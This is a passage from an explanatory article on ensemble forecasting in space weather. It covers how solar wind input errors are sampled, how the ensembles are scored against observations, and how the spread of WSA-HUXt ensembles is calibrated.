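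$$\varepsilon_X(t) = X_{\text{ACE}}(t) - X_{\text{Geotail}}(t)$$

The data run from January 1999 to December 2005. Geotail was in the right place for only part of that time, which left 884,658 one-minute errors, or about 614 days' worth.

Drawing a random error from this record for each minute of a new storm produces an unrealistic solar wind, because real errors can last much longer than a minute. Suppose the north–south part of the magnetic field is typically wrong by 2 nT. Separate draws every minute would make the field jitter by a few nanoteslas, and the errors would nearly cancel over an hour, leaving an average error of about 0.3 nT. In reality, ACE may spend the whole hour in a different region of the solar wind from the one that strikes Earth, and its error may stay near 2 nT throughout. A steady error like that changes a simulated storm much more than rapid jitter does.

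Morley and colleagues also tried a model in which each error depends on the error one minute earlier. The result still fluctuated too fast, because real errors persist for longer than a one-minute memory allows. They settled on a method called block resampling:

1. Pick a random minute in the seven-year error record.
2. Copy the next 60 minutes of errors in the wind speed and in the two parts of the magnetic field perpendicular to the Sun–Earth line.
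3. Apply them to one hour of ACE data from the storm.
4. Pick a new random minute for the next hour, and continue to the end of the storm.

Each block preserves how the errors persist from minute to minute. An hour is long enough because the solar wind travels 1.1 to 2.9 million km in that time, several times the width of a typical region.

All three variables use the same block because their errors tend to occur together. If the field at Earth has the same direction as at ACE but is stronger, both measured components will be too weak. Drawing the errors from different hours would lose this correlation and could turn the field in directions that real errors seldom produce.

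The method can make the errors jump where one block meets the next, and it assumes that the errors don't depend on the type of wind. That is roughly true for the magnetic field, but errors in speed are larger in fast wind. Most of the record comes from wind slower than 500 km/s, so the ensemble will probably be too narrow in fast wind, which often accompanies storms, and too wide in slow wind.

### The storm of 5 April 2010

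Morley and colleagues used this method to make the 40 members of their April 2010 ensemble, described earlier. Both these members and the unperturbed run used SWMF in the same configuration as NOAA's forecasts.

The ensemble mean predicted Sym-H better than the unperturbed run, reducing the mean absolute error by nearly 2 nT, a small gain for a storm in which Dst fell to −73 nT. Some of this improvement may come from smoothing, as in the solar wind ensembles. The ensemble mean also had a smaller average bias, but both it and the unperturbed run made the disturbance too weak before the storm and too strong during it, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

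Kp was less sensitive to the solar wind errors because its scale is nearly logarithmic. The researchers didn't score the Kp forecasts, since one day has only eight Kp values.

For dB/dt, which matters most to power grids, they divided the day into 20-minute windows and checked whether the peak in each window exceeded a threshold. The unperturbed run gives a yes or no directly. For the ensemble, they predicted a crossing if at least half of the 40 members did.

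They scored both forecasts with the Heidke skill score, which compares the proportion of correct forecasts, $PC$, with the proportion that chance would give, $PC_{\text{ref}}$:

$$HSS = \frac{PC - PC_{\text{ref}}}{1 - PC_{\text{ref}}}$$

The score compares a forecast with a chance forecast, which predicts crossings just as often but at random times. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0. Correcting for chance is necessary because most windows have no crossings, so even a poor forecast is usually right.

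The table combines 11 ground stations, with a threshold of 0.3 nT per second. The published rates imply the following counts for the 792 windows:

| | Unperturbed run | Ensemble vote |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings predicted correctly | 134 | 144 |
| Crossings missed | 123 | 113 |
| False alarms | 19 | 20 |
| Quiet windows predicted correctly | 516 | 515 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.543 | 0.577 |

The unperturbed run was right in 82% of the windows, and chance would have given 61%. Its score is therefore (0.82 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.54. The ensemble vote correctly predicted ten more crossings, with one more false alarm.

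Morley and colleagues concluded that the improvement was not statistically significant. They estimated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of windows, and the intervals for the two forecasts overlapped. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because this procedure treats every window as independent even though a single storm drove the disturbance at all 11 stations.

Results for individual stations depend on even fewer events. At Newport, in the northwestern United States, only five windows had a crossing. The unperturbed run caught one of them and gave five false alarms, while the vote caught two and gave one false alarm. This raised the score from 0.115 to 0.473, although both confidence intervals include zero. At Yellowknife, in northern Canada, the vote raised the score from 0.469 to 0.531 at a threshold of 0.7 nT per second. At 1.1 nT per second, it lowered the score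 from 0.474 to 0.417 because it caught seven crossings instead of eight.

### Separating input errors from model errors

The ensemble can also help explain why a forecast failed. From the 40 runs, Morley and colleagues calculated a band that should contain the observation 95% of the time if the only errors were in the three perturbed inputs. If the observation lies inside the band, an error in the solar wind measurement could explain the miss. If the observation falls far outside, the cause is probably a fault in the model or an input that the ensemble did not vary.

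At Newport, the observed dB/dt crossed the threshold between 09:00 and 10:00. The unperturbed run missed this, but the observation lay within the ensemble's range, so a slightly different solar wind could explain the miss. A brief surge at Newport near 18:00 lay well outside the ensemble's range, so errors of the usual size in solar wind speed and magnetic field could not explain it. At Yellowknife, all the members behaved alike between 06:00 and 07:00, and none reproduced the observed activity.

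A correct 95% band will still miss one observation in 20, or three or four of a station's 72 windows in a day. One narrow miss means little, but a large miss or a long run of misses in the same direction is worth investigating. For Sym-H, Morley and colleagues suggest that the grid may be too coarse and that the values for the density and composition of the plasma sheet, a layer of hot plasma in the magnetosphere's tail, may be wrong.

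Using the same solar wind density in every ensemble member probably also made the bands too narrow, because density affects how hard the wind presses on the magnetosphere. Morley and colleagues did not vary it because Geotail's density readings differed systematically from those upstream, and nobody had cross-calibrated the two for the data set the team used.

They also did not try to find the best voting rule. The ensemble predicted 164 crossings when 257 occurred, so a 50% vote was too strict, at least for this storm. Requiring only 30% of the members to agree would have caught more crossings but produced more false alarms. The voting rule mattered in a later ensemble too, which combined five models of ground magnetic disturbances and covered six storms, including this one. All five models predicted too few crossings, so the ensemble's skill fell as more of them had to agree. When at least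 two had to agree, it did worse than the operational model alone.

### NOAA's single run

NOAA's Geospace forecast was a single deterministic run when Morley and colleagues published their study in 2018, and it probably still is. At a National Academies workshop in April 2022, Eric Adamson of NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center said the center had no ensembles formally in operation. Ensembles were in development, but the early work focused on CMEs and the ambient solar wind. Dan Welling, a co-author of the 2018 study, said the use of ensembles in magnetosphere modeling was very limited.

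One obstacle is the computing power required. Running 40 members in real time would take about 3,400 processor cores, even on the coarser grid of the 2018 study. Another is that the benefit is still uncertain. Welling asked for structured studies of how much ensembles improve the forecasts and how many members they need.

Several spacecraft near L1 would also help by measuring directly how much the solar wind varies from place to place, and modelers could use their measurements to make ensemble members. Welling also suggested reweighting the members with measurements from just upstream of the bow shock, much as CME forecasters can use images of a CME on its way to Earth. The reweighted forecast would be more accurate but would come only minutes before the wind arrived.

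For a project on extreme storms, Morley, Welling and colleagues (2020) extended the ensemble to the power grid in *Predicting Space Weather Impacts on the North American Power Grid*. They used each member's magnetic disturbance and a model of ground conductivity to calculate an electric field, which then drove a model of the North American transmission system. The output is a range of currents and transformer temperatures, which is closer to what a grid operator needs than a range of dB/dt. However, perturbing the solar wind doesn't account for errors in the ground and grid models, which also affect the results.

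### Radiation belts: density and wave strength

Radiation belt models need inputs that no spacecraft at L1 can provide. Electrons in the belts gain energy from chorus waves, natural radio waves that travel through the plasma along Earth's magnetic field. Each encounter changes an electron's energy and direction slightly, and a standard model treats the total effect of many encounters as diffusion:

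$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} = \sum_i \frac{1}{J}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\left(J D_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Here $f$ describes how many electrons have each energy and pitch angle, which is the angle between an electron's motion and the magnetic field. Energy and pitch angle are the coordinates $x_i$, and $J$ accounts for this choice of coordinates. The coefficients $D_i$ set how fast the electrons spread out in energy and pitch angle. They depend on the strength, frequency and location of the waves, and on the density of the surrounding plasma. Modelers usually set these wave and plasma properties to averages from past observations.

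Camporeale, Shprits and colleagues (2016), in *On the propagation of uncertainties in radiation belt simulations*, published the first study of how errors in such inputs affect the result. They simulated an idealized storm in which Kp rises from 2 to a peak over one day, stays there for a day and returns to 2 by the fifth day. The electrons were on magnetic field lines that cross the equator about 4.5 Earth radii from Earth's center. The researchers varied three inputs, each with a bell curve:

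| Input | Best estimate | Values tried | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Kp | 6 | 5 | ±2 standard deviations |
| Highest latitude the waves reach | 35° by day, 15° by night | 5 | ±2 standard deviations |
| Electron density | 23.5 per cm³ by day, 15.8 by night | 9 | ±1 standard deviation |

They ran every combination, which gave 5 × 5 × 9 = 225 members, and weighted each one by the probability of its inputs.

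The uncertainty was much larger for the most energetic electrons. At 500 keV (thousand electron volts), the ensemble mean was close to the run with the most probable inputs. At 2 MeV (million electron volts), the two differed by almost a factor of two at large pitch angles. After three days, the possible fluxes there covered about two orders of magnitude, with nearly equal probability across the whole range, so any single run would give very little information about the real flux.

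Camporeale and colleagues then changed one input at a time. Varying density alone produced a spread comparable to that of the whole ensemble, even though they varied it over only one standard deviation in each direction, compared with two for the other inputs. Varying Kp or wave latitude produced much less spread. The density distribution was also the best supported of the three, since it came from a statistical analysis of spacecraft measurements.

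Running only a high and a low case to save computing time can produce a range that excludes the best-estimate result. In the runs for wave latitude, the middle latitude was the best estimate, and at 500 keV it gave a flux outside the range between the two extremes.

Because the storm was imaginary, this ensemble's range couldn't be checked against measured flux. In *Ensemble Modeling of Radiation Belt Electron Acceleration by Chorus Waves*, Hua, Bortnik and colleagues (2023) modeled the real storm of 9 October 2012 and compared the results with measurements from NASA's Van Allen Probes, two spacecraft that flew through the belts. They varied four inputs: the amplitude of the chorus waves, the frequency at which the waves are strongest, the background magnetic field and the electron density.

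Their input distributions came from Van Allen Probes measurements in 11 similar storms. They divided each measurement by its storm's median, which gave a distribution of relative changes. They then took 11 levels of each of the four inputs, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and simulated 18 hours for each of the $11^4$ = 14,641 combinations.

Errors in wave amplitude had the largest effect on the simulated flux, followed in order by errors in density, peak frequency and the magnetic field. This ranking is consistent with the earlier study, which found density most important among three inputs but had no separate input for wave amplitude. In that study, wave amplitude varied only with Kp, so the ensemble left out differences in amplitude between storms with the same Kp.

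Hua and colleagues found that the simulated flux could be wrong by four orders of magnitude. The worst combination, with strong high-frequency waves, low density and a weak magnetic field, overestimated the flux at 7 MeV by about eight orders of magnitude. They fitted a bell curve to each input and used the curves to calculate each member's probability, because a grid of percentiles contains as many runs at the 1st percentile as at the 50th, and counting members equally would make extreme cases look much too common.

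The more probable members were more accurate. When all four inputs lay between the 36th and 62nd percentiles, most of the simulated fluxes were between 100 times too low and three times too high. Hua and colleagues consider this a reasonable estimate of how the electrons behaved. This is much better than four orders of magnitude, but a satellite operator would still find a factor of 100 hard to use.

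The probability calculation also treats the four inputs as independent, as did the one in the 2016 study. Hua and colleagues note that very low densities mostly occur in strong storms, which can also distort the magnetic field. If conditions that favor high fluxes tend to occur together, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates how often the most dangerous cases occur.

The important inputs differ again when the belts are losing electrons. *Ensemble Modeling of Radiation Belt Electron Flux Decay Following a Geomagnetic Storm* (2022) has a similar design, with four inputs at 11 levels each. It covers about six days after a storm in November 2015, in a region closer to Earth where a different kind of wave, plasmaspheric hiss, scatters electrons out of the belts. The hiss amplitude caused most of the error, while density, frequency and magnetic field had relatively little effect.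 Better measurements of wave amplitude would therefore improve forecasts of both acceleration and loss, while better density measurements would mainly improve forecasts of acceleration.

### The ring current: an uncertain voltage and missing losses

In *Effects of Uncertainties in Electric Field Boundary Conditions for Ring Current Simulations*, Chen, O'Brien and colleagues (2018) used an ensemble to decide whether to improve a model's inputs or its physics. Their model simulates the ring current, whose strength largely determines Dst. The model needs an electric field at its boundary. This field depends on the voltage across the polar cap, the region around each magnetic pole where field lines connect to the solar wind. A higher voltage drives more plasma inward from the tail and strengthens the ring current.

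Modelers usually take this voltage from an empirical formula. Chen and colleagues compared one such formula with satellite measurements to find how large its errors were and how long they lasted. From these statistics they generated 20 random but realistic voltage histories for each of two large storms, in August 2000 and August 2005. They ran the model once with each history and once with the unaltered formula. Their method creates new error series with the same statistics, unlike the block resampling used by Morley and colleagues, which copies pieces of old ones.

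While the August 2000 storm was growing, the observed Dst stayed within the range of the simulations, so uncertainty in the voltage could explain the difference between model and observation. But late in the recovery of both storms, the simulated Dst consistently recovered less than the observed Dst. An observation should fall outside the range of a reliable 20-member ensemble only about 10% of the time, so a persistent error in one direction suggests a fault that all the members share.

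Chen and colleagues concluded that the model needs better calculations of how particles leave the ring current. The timing of the error supports this, because a storm recovers when losses exceed the supply of new particles. The evidence is not conclusive, because the ensemble varied only the voltage, and another fixed input, such as the amount of plasma entering from the tail, could also contribute. But even perfect voltages would probably leave most of the recovery error in place, so modelers have a practical reason to work on other parts of the model before the voltage formula.

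### The upper atmosphere: sunlight, storms and weather from below

The thermosphere and ionosphere depend heavily on the Sun's ultraviolet and X-ray light, which heats the gas and strips electrons from its atoms. Many models estimate this light from F10.7, a measure of the Sun's radio brightness. Modelers often create ensembles by varying F10.7 and Kp. In slides for the 2022 workshop, Nick Pedatella warned that these ensembles may not reflect the real uncertainty in either the inputs or the model, and that their spread is too small in some regions and at some times.

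*Quantifying the Impact of Solar Irradiance Uncertainty on Thermosphere-Ionosphere Variability* (2025) uses measurements taken by two solar spacecraft between 2010 and 2018 to work out how much the Sun's brightness varies, and how uncertain it is, at wavelengths from 0.1 to 190 nanometers. It then uses these statistics to perturb the sunlight in WACCM-X, a model that extends from the ground to the upper atmosphere. WACCM-X is a research model, and *Advancing Heliophysics and Space Weather Modeling through Open Science* (2026) confirms that no forecast center uses it operationally.

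The study compares four ensembles, which cover December 2021 according to NCAR's *Quantifying the Impact of Solar Irradiance Uncertainty on Thermosphere-Ionosphere Variability* dataset. Two used an older method based on an empirical formula for sunlight, one used the new statistics, and one used them with twice the spread. The study also checks the results against satellite measurements of gas density, gas temperature and electron density.

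Temperature and electron density responded strongly to the uncertainty in sunlight, especially above 200 km. Soft X-rays had a particularly large influence on electron density in the lower ionosphere. The ensemble based on the new statistics had the most realistic spread and agreed well with all three sets of measurements. The other three ensembles had too much or too little spread.

This is good evidence for measuring input errors instead of choosing a convenient percentage. But a spread that matches the observations doesn't prove that sunlight caused the variation. Geomagnetic activity and waves from the lower atmosphere also changed conditions that month, and the model has its own errors. If the sunlight perturbations alone reproduce all of the observed variation, they may be compensating for these other sources, and the same ensemble could be too narrow during a storm.

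During storms, energy from the magnetosphere matters more. *Effects of High-Latitude Forcing Uncertainty on the Low-Latitude and Midlatitude Ionosphere* (2018) describes an ensemble for the April 2010 storm that Morley and colleagues also studied. Its members differ in either the electric potential at high latitudes or the energy that auroral particles bring in. Eos reports that the resulting changes in electron density were below 20% in quiet conditions and the variability typically doubled during the storm. Uncertainty in the auroral particles had little effect at middle and low latitudes, so a forecaster who needs GPS corrections there should use most of the available runs to vary the electric potential.

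Unlike the sunlight study, *Quantifying uncertainties in the quiet-time ionosphere-thermosphere* holds solar radiation fixed and varies the solar wind in an ensemble of runs of NOAA's WAM-IPE model. A neural network generates artificial but realistic solar wind histories for the members. Neither study gives the total uncertainty, and neither would adding their results. In *Effects of Forcing Uncertainties on the Thermospheric and Ionospheric States*, Hsu and Pedatella found that the combined effect of several uncertain drivers is not the sum of their separate effects, so a forecasting ensemble has to vary the drivers together.

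Even that may not be enough at lower altitudes. Above roughly 400 km, the upper atmosphere mostly follows its drivers, but lower down it behaves more like ordinary weather, with chaotic changes of its own. Pedatella's slides suggest that these changes may be important in the lower thermosphere and the bottom of the ionosphere, and for forecasts less than 24 hours ahead. An ensemble there also needs runs that start from different states, as in weather forecasting.

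## Calibrating an ensemble: adjusting its inputs and outputs

Many of the ensembles described so far had too little spread, and a few had too much. Forecasters can correct this by changing the perturbation scale, which is the size of the changes made to the inputs, and running the ensemble again. Alternatively, they can keep the same runs and correct the probabilities afterwards, which is called post-processing.

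Weather centers mostly use post-processing because their models take too much computing time to run repeatedly with different perturbation scales. Solar wind forecasters have good reason to adjust the inputs first, because most of the uncertainty lies in the conditions near the Sun and HUXt is fast enough to test hundreds of scales.

### What post-processing leaves unchanged

Suppose 80 of 100 ensemble members predict fast wind on Thursday, but in the past fast wind has followed only 55% of such forecasts. Post-processing replaces 80% with 55%, which is all a user interested in Thursday's wind speed needs. But it doesn't change the simulated wind, so if a CME erupts, it will still run into fast wind in 80 of the members, and too many of them will predict an early arrival. In the earlier drag calculation, a background wind 100 km/s faster brought the CME to Earth about three hours sooner.

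Changing the perturbation scale alters the solar wind in each member, which also affects a CME simulated through that wind. Forecasters could also extend a correction to the CME by weighting the members, but they can't tell from a corrected probability alone which members should get less weight.

Post-processing is better than adjusting the inputs at removing a bias that all the members share. Subtracting the average error of recent forecasts would probably have removed much of the 106 km/s bias of early 2020, which tilting the WSA map could not have done.

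Da Silva and colleagues produced very reliable probabilities by using the errors of similar past forecasts to put a distribution around each WSA prediction. Their 50% intervals contained between 50.0% and 50.6% of the observed solar wind speeds at lead times of one to seven days. Even a fixed bell curve as wide as the model's typical error missed the stated percentages by only three to five points on average. Both methods need a long archive of past forecasts, which is hard to build for a model that is slow to run.

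### The first calibration of a solar wind ensemble

In 2024, Edward-Inatimi and colleagues published the first formal calibration of a solar wind ensemble. They used the random tilts and rotations described earlier, with near-Sun speeds from the MAS model. The size of the tilts depends on $\sigma_{\text{lat}}$, and the size of the rotations depends on $\sigma_{\text{lon}}$. The researchers tried nine values of each, from 0 to 40 degrees in steps of 5, and ran 100 members for each of the 81 combinations.

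The runs covered Solar Cycle 24, the 11-year cycle that began in late 2008, and the researchers analyzed quiet, intermediate and active periods separately. They simulated about 325,000 days of solar wind in total, which took roughly 1,000 core hours with HUXt and would have taken more than 100,000 with a full MHD model.

They measured how far each rank histogram was from flat with

$$\chi^2 = n(m+1)\sum_{k=1}^{m+1}\left(\frac{n_k}{n}-\frac{1}{m+1}\right)^2$$

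Here $n$ is the number of forecast times, $m$ the number of members and $n_k$ the number of observations in slot $k$. A flat histogram gives zero. A calibrated 100-member ensemble with independent forecasts would give about 100 by chance alone. Hourly forecasts aren't independent, so the values are more useful for comparing ensembles than for judging one alone.

In the quiet periods, the histogram was flattest with 20 degrees in latitude and 10 in longitude. The researchers then compared the 21 combinations whose $\chi^2$ was within 5% of the lowest with the other 60. On average, the Brier score of the 21 was 0.025, or 9%, lower.

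They also used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which measures how well a forecast separates events from non-events. Each point on the usual curve represents a probability cutoff, with a warning issued whenever the forecast exceeds it. The curve plots the share of events that had a warning against the share of non-events that had one. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

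In the earlier 100-day example, the forecaster gave a 60% chance on 20 days and 10% on the other 80. Warning only on the 60% days catches half of the 20 events and gives false alarms on 10 of the 80 quiet days. The area under the ROC curve is 0.69. Halving every probability would not change the area, because the curve depends only on how the forecasts rank from lowest to highest.

The 21 better-calibrated combinations had an average ROC area 0.01 higher, which the researchers give as a 2.5% increase. Allowing for rounding, both figures can be right only if the starting area was about 0.6 or less, which isn't far above chance. However, the areas aren't directly comparable with those of other forecasts, because the researchers drew their curves unusually, by holding the probability cutoff fixed and varying the wind speed that counts as an event.

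The 9% improvement is also relative to a weak baseline. The other 60 combinations include ensembles with no perturbation and ensembles with tilts and rotations of 40 degrees, which few forecasters would choose. The result shows that a flatter histogram goes with somewhat better scores, but it doesn't show how much a forecaster would gain over a sensible first guess.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

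Even the best of these ensembles was overconfident when it gave a high probability of fast wind. Near solar minimum, a tilted path usually crosses faster wind than Earth's own path does, so too many members predict high speeds. To correct this, the researchers tried a post-processing method called Platt scaling:

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta p+b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of members that predict the event and $\tilde{p}$ is the corrected probability. The two constants, $\theta$ and $b$, come from fitting the formula to past forecasts and outcomes. For example, with $\theta = 4$ and $b = -3$, a share of 80% becomes a probability of 55%, and 20% becomes 10%.

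The corrected probabilities lay closer to the diagonal of the reliability diagram, especially for the highest speeds. The researchers tested the formula on the same quiet-Sun data they had used to fit it, not on new forecasts. The formula has only two constants and was fitted to about five years of data, so overfitting is probably a smaller danger than a change in the Sun's behavior. Platt scaling keeps the forecasts ranked in the same order of probability, so it can't improve an ensemble's ability to distinguish fast-wind days from slow-wind days.

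Edward-Inatimi and colleagues recommend post-processing the ensemble only after it includes CMEs. If forecasters correct the ambient wind first and then add a CME, the corrected probabilities will no longer describe the wind that the CME travels through.

### Calibrating WSA-HUXt

MAS is mainly a research model, so the next step was to calibrate an ensemble based on WSA, which forecast centers use. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues did this in 2026, using WSA maps updated daily instead of one map per solar rotation. They proceeded as follows:

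1. Take the daily maps for June to December 2020, when the Sun was quiet, and for all of 2023, near solar maximum. This gave 195 and 365 days.
2. Choose a pair of values for $\sigma_{\text{lat}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{lon}}$, and make 100 members for each day.
3. Repeat for every whole number of degrees from 0 to 40 in both directions, a total of 41 × 41 = 1,681 pairs.
4. Remove CMEs from the observed wind speeds, because the simulations contained none.
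5. Test the ensembles with the rank histogram, then the reliability and resolution parts of the Brier score, then the CRPS at different lead times, and finally an estimate of the forecasts' economic value.

For the Brier score, an event was wind in the top 10% of observed speeds, which meant above 507 km/s in 2020 and above 553 km/s in 2023. The first three tests gave quite different answers:

| Test | 2020, quiet Sun | 2023, near solar maximum |
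|---|---|---|
| Rank histogram | Much flatter above 4° in latitude; no upper limit in longitude | Flattest at implausibly large scales |
| Reliability for fast wind | Best with no perturbation; worse as the latitude scale grows | Good below about 5°, and again at very large scales |
| Resolution for fast wind | High near 10° in latitude with no rotation, and in a region starting at about 5° in latitude and 10° in longitude | Best between about 5° and 10° |
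| CRPS | Worse above 5° in latitude; longitude matters less | Better with any perturbation; little further gain above 10° |

No pair of values did best on every test. The researchers recommend 4 to 10 degrees in latitude and 6 to 15 degrees in longitude, with higher values for users who want the most realistic picture of the uncertainty and lower values for users who need a clear basis for a decision. For the University of Reading's operational forecast, they adopted 5 degrees in latitude and 8 degrees in longitude.

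The researchers chose these values by judging how to balance several measures, and another group could reasonably choose differently. The researchers also report scores for the same two periods they used to choose the values. Testing the values on a later year would show how well they work outside those periods.

### Why the measures disagree

The rank histogram improves with larger rotations because it doesn't measure how specific a forecast is. A $\sigma_{\text{lon}}$ of 40 degrees shifts fast streams by about three days in either direction. Each member then has fast wind at a different time, and the ensemble approaches the long-run mix of speeds. Such an ensemble can produce a flat histogram, as random draws from past observations do, even though it gives little information about when the next stream will arrive.

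The reliability term in the table covers only fast wind. In 2020, larger tilts moved more members out of the slow wind near the equator, so the ensemble predicted speeds above 507 km/s too often. The same tilts could still improve the rank histogram, which covers all speeds, by bringing more observations inside the ensemble's range.

The good reliability of the unperturbed run in 2020 is less impressive than it looks, because a single run gives only 0% or 100% and can score well on a rare event by mostly giving 0%. Suppose fast wind occurs 10% of the time. A forecaster who always gives 0% has a reliability term of $(0-0.1)^2 = 0.01$, and one who always gives 25% has $(0.25-0.1)^2 = 0.0225$. The first has the better (lower) score, but a constant forecast of 0% is useless as a warning.

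A forecaster who always gives the same probability has no resolution, so measuring resolution detects this kind of forecast. It also limits how large the tilts can be. In 2020, resolution fell once the tilted paths extended beyond the band of slow wind, because the ensemble then predicted fast streams on days when none came. In 2023, only scales of around 5 degrees gave both good reliability and good resolution.

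The CRPS combines both qualities, but an ensemble can easily beat the unperturbed run on it. If a single run's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 km/s, its CRPS is 80 km/s. Putting a fixed bell curve of the right width around the same forecast reduces the CRPS to 56 km/s, even though the curve contains no information about which days are harder to predict. Some of the ensemble's advantage over the single run in 2023 must therefore come from simply having a spread. Comparing the ensemble with a fixed bell curve would show how much the tilts and rotations add.

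### Different scales for different lead times

The best perturbation scale also depends on lead time. In 2023, changing the longitude scale made little difference to the CRPS during the first three days. From three to ten days, larger rotations consistently improved it. At short lead times, large perturbations reduced resolution without much benefit.

This is roughly what we would expect from the geometry. Wind that takes four days to reach Earth and arrives ten days from now will leave the Sun in six days. Its source is now nearly 80 degrees east of the center of the visible disk, close to the edge, where telescopes measure the magnetic field poorly, so the timing of the stream is less certain than that of a stream whose source faces Earth today.

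The 2020 results fit this explanation less well. The ensemble's skill was highest six to seven days ahead, although today's map should best describe the wind that arrives in three to five days. The researchers suspect that seven months of data was too little. That period covers only about eight solar rotations, so a few well-predicted streams could produce such a peak.

Reading's values of 5 and 8 degrees are therefore a compromise between lead times as well as between measures. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues suggest tuning several ensembles, each for a different lead time, and combining them.

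### From 20 degrees to 5

The best latitude scale fell from 20 degrees for MAS to about 5 for WSA. The two studies differed in the coronal model, the distance from the Sun at which HUXt starts, the age of the maps and the treatment of CMEs. They also chose the scale differently, with the MAS value based on the rank histogram alone. The researchers had warned in 2024 against applying the MAS values to WSA, and the new figure supports that warning.

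How well a given tilt works also depends on the state of the Sun. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues found that 20 degrees closely matched the width of the slow wind band in the MAS maps for the quiet part of Solar Cycle 24. They suggest that MAS gets the overall shape of the band right and that the tilts represent errors in the finer details. But a tilt as large as the band often takes the path out of the slow wind, so the match may partly reflect the point beyond which larger tilts add no new speeds to the ensemble. The band was also unusually broad in that cycle. With the narrower band of Solar Cycle 23, the same tilts would make the members cover almost every possible ambient wind speed, and the spread would no longer be a good measure of the uncertainty.

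### The failure near solar maximum

Both calibrations failed when the Sun was active. The rank histogram kept improving as the perturbations grew, even when they were much larger than any plausible error in the position of the solar wind pattern.

For the MAS ensembles, one likely reason was that the observations included CMEs, which the model did not simulate. Another was that the MAS wind varied less from place to place near solar maximum, with slow wind at a wide range of latitudes, so even a large tilt changed the speed only a little. Using one map per rotation may have made the problem worse, since the Sun's magnetic field changes quickly during active periods.

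The WSA study removed the CMEs and used daily maps, but its ensemble still needed implausibly large perturbations in 2023, so CMEs and old maps can't be the whole explanation. Much of the remaining error probably comes from sources that tilting and rotating the map doesn't represent, such as errors in the formula that converts magnetic field to wind speed.

For example, suppose a forecaster uses larger tilts to cover an error of this kind. The wind pattern's position has an error with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the speed formula has an independent error with a standard deviation of 60 km/s. The wind speed changes by 20 km/s per degree of latitude along half of Earth's path and by only 2 km/s per degree along the other half.

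| | Where speed changes steeply | Where speed is nearly uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 85 km/s | 60 km/s |
| Spread with the true displacement, 3° | 60 km/s | 6 km/s |
| Spread with an inflated displacement, 5.2° | 104 km/s | 10 km/s |

Inflating the displacement to 5.2 degrees makes the ensemble's average variance match that of the error. But the spread is too large where the speed changes steeply, and only about a sixth of what it should be where the wind is nearly uniform. Near solar maximum, more of the map is nearly uniform, so the displacement needed to match the average variance increases.

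### Should forecasters inflate the inputs?

The practical argument for inflation is that users need probabilities that match how often events occur, whatever the source of the error, and nobody yet knows how to represent every source separately. Tilting a finished map takes little computation, and each member is still a complete solar wind that a CME can travel through. In 2023, even small perturbations gave a better CRPS than the single run.

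The main objection to inflation is that it hides the cause of the error. A forecaster who sees a flat histogram might conclude that the maps are out of place by 20 degrees and try to improve the magnetograms, when the error comes from the speed formula. The tuned value may also stop working when the Sun or the model changes. And as the example shows, the ensemble can have the right spread on average but the wrong spread on most days, which defeats much of the purpose of running one.

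Modest inflation seems reasonable for an operational forecast, provided that forecasters check it separately for fast and slow wind and retune it when conditions change. But when only implausibly large perturbations give a good fit, as in 2023, it is better to look for the source of error that the ensemble leaves out. Edward-Inatimi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and propose perturbing the coefficients of the WSA formula.

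### Perturbing the speed formula

Varying these coefficients would change the wind speeds themselves, whereas tilting or rotating the map only moves existing speeds to different places. Forecast centers often keep the coefficients at fixed default values, according to *Neural Enhancement of the Traditional Wang-Sheeley-Arge Solar Wind Relation* (2025), so the formula doesn't adapt to changes in the Sun.

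Choosing realistic values is difficult because the formula has up to eight coefficients, and different combinations can give similar speeds. When Issan and colleagues fitted five parameters to measured wind speeds, the data constrained the maximum speed almost not at all, and its distribution after the fit was about as wide as the one they had assumed beforehand. A higher maximum speed could also offset a lower value of $\beta$, the first number inside the formula's large brackets. Drawing such coefficients independently would produce many combinations that no observations support.

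One option is to refit the coefficients regularly. *Forecasting the Ambient Solar Wind with Numerical Models. II* describes a system that uses wind measurements from the previous solar rotation to adjust the coefficients for the next forecast. For 2006 to 2015, this improved every combination of coronal and solar wind model tested. Issan and colleagues doubt that the approach can work for an ensemble, because the best-fitting values changed so much from one rotation to the next. But large changes in the coefficients need not change the predicted speeds much, since one coefficient can compensate for another. Forecasting each rotation with the coefficient distribution fitted to the previous one, then scoring the probabilities, would test the idea more directly.

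Another option is a simpler formula, like the one in *Adapted empirical modelling of near-Sun solar-wind speeds for use in ensemble forecasts*, which Edward-Inatimi, Owens and colleagues (2026) presented at the European Geosciences Union's annual meeting. They worked backward from ten years of wind measurements to estimate the speeds at 21.5 solar radii, then tried several equations and three ways of fitting them. To limit overfitting, they chose a method that matches the overall distribution of speeds.

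When coupled to HUXt, the new equation reproduced past solar wind at Earth about as well as WSA did. Forecasters can easily perturb it to represent errors in speed and refit it for coronal models with different boundary heights. Its main weakness is that it produces less variation in speed than WSA on average, and the existing ensemble already has too little variation near solar maximum. The researchers have so far presented the equation as a tool for building ensembles, not as a replacement for WSA. Its value for calibration will depend on whether perturbing it gives a realistic spread in active years without very large tilts.

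Adding speed errors will also make the tuning harder. A third perturbation scale with 41 values would raise the number of combinations from 1,681 to 68,921, and several might fit equally well for different reasons. Forecasters could reduce this difficulty by estimating the position errors separately, for example from the differences between equally plausible magnetic maps, and tuning only the rest.

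### CMEs still need calibrating

Both calibrations covered only the ambient wind. The operational system at the University of Reading also perturbs CMEs, and the sizes of those perturbations must be realistic too. In a poster, MOSWOC, the Met Office's space weather operations center, describes its 24-member CME ensemble as very useful to forecasters but "built upon ad-hoc assumptions". The center has researched a replacement.

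Calibrating a CME ensemble is harder because there is much less data. The WSA-HUXt study had thousands of hourly wind speeds to check its forecasts against, while the first 18 months of real-time CME ensembles at NASA's modeling center provided only 17 usable arrivals. A rank histogram for 24 members has 25 slots, so 17 arrivals would leave at least eight of them empty even if the ensemble were perfect. Forecasters will probably have to pool many years of CMEs, or estimate the input errors directly by having several analysts measure the same eruptions.

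## When a probability helps a user decide

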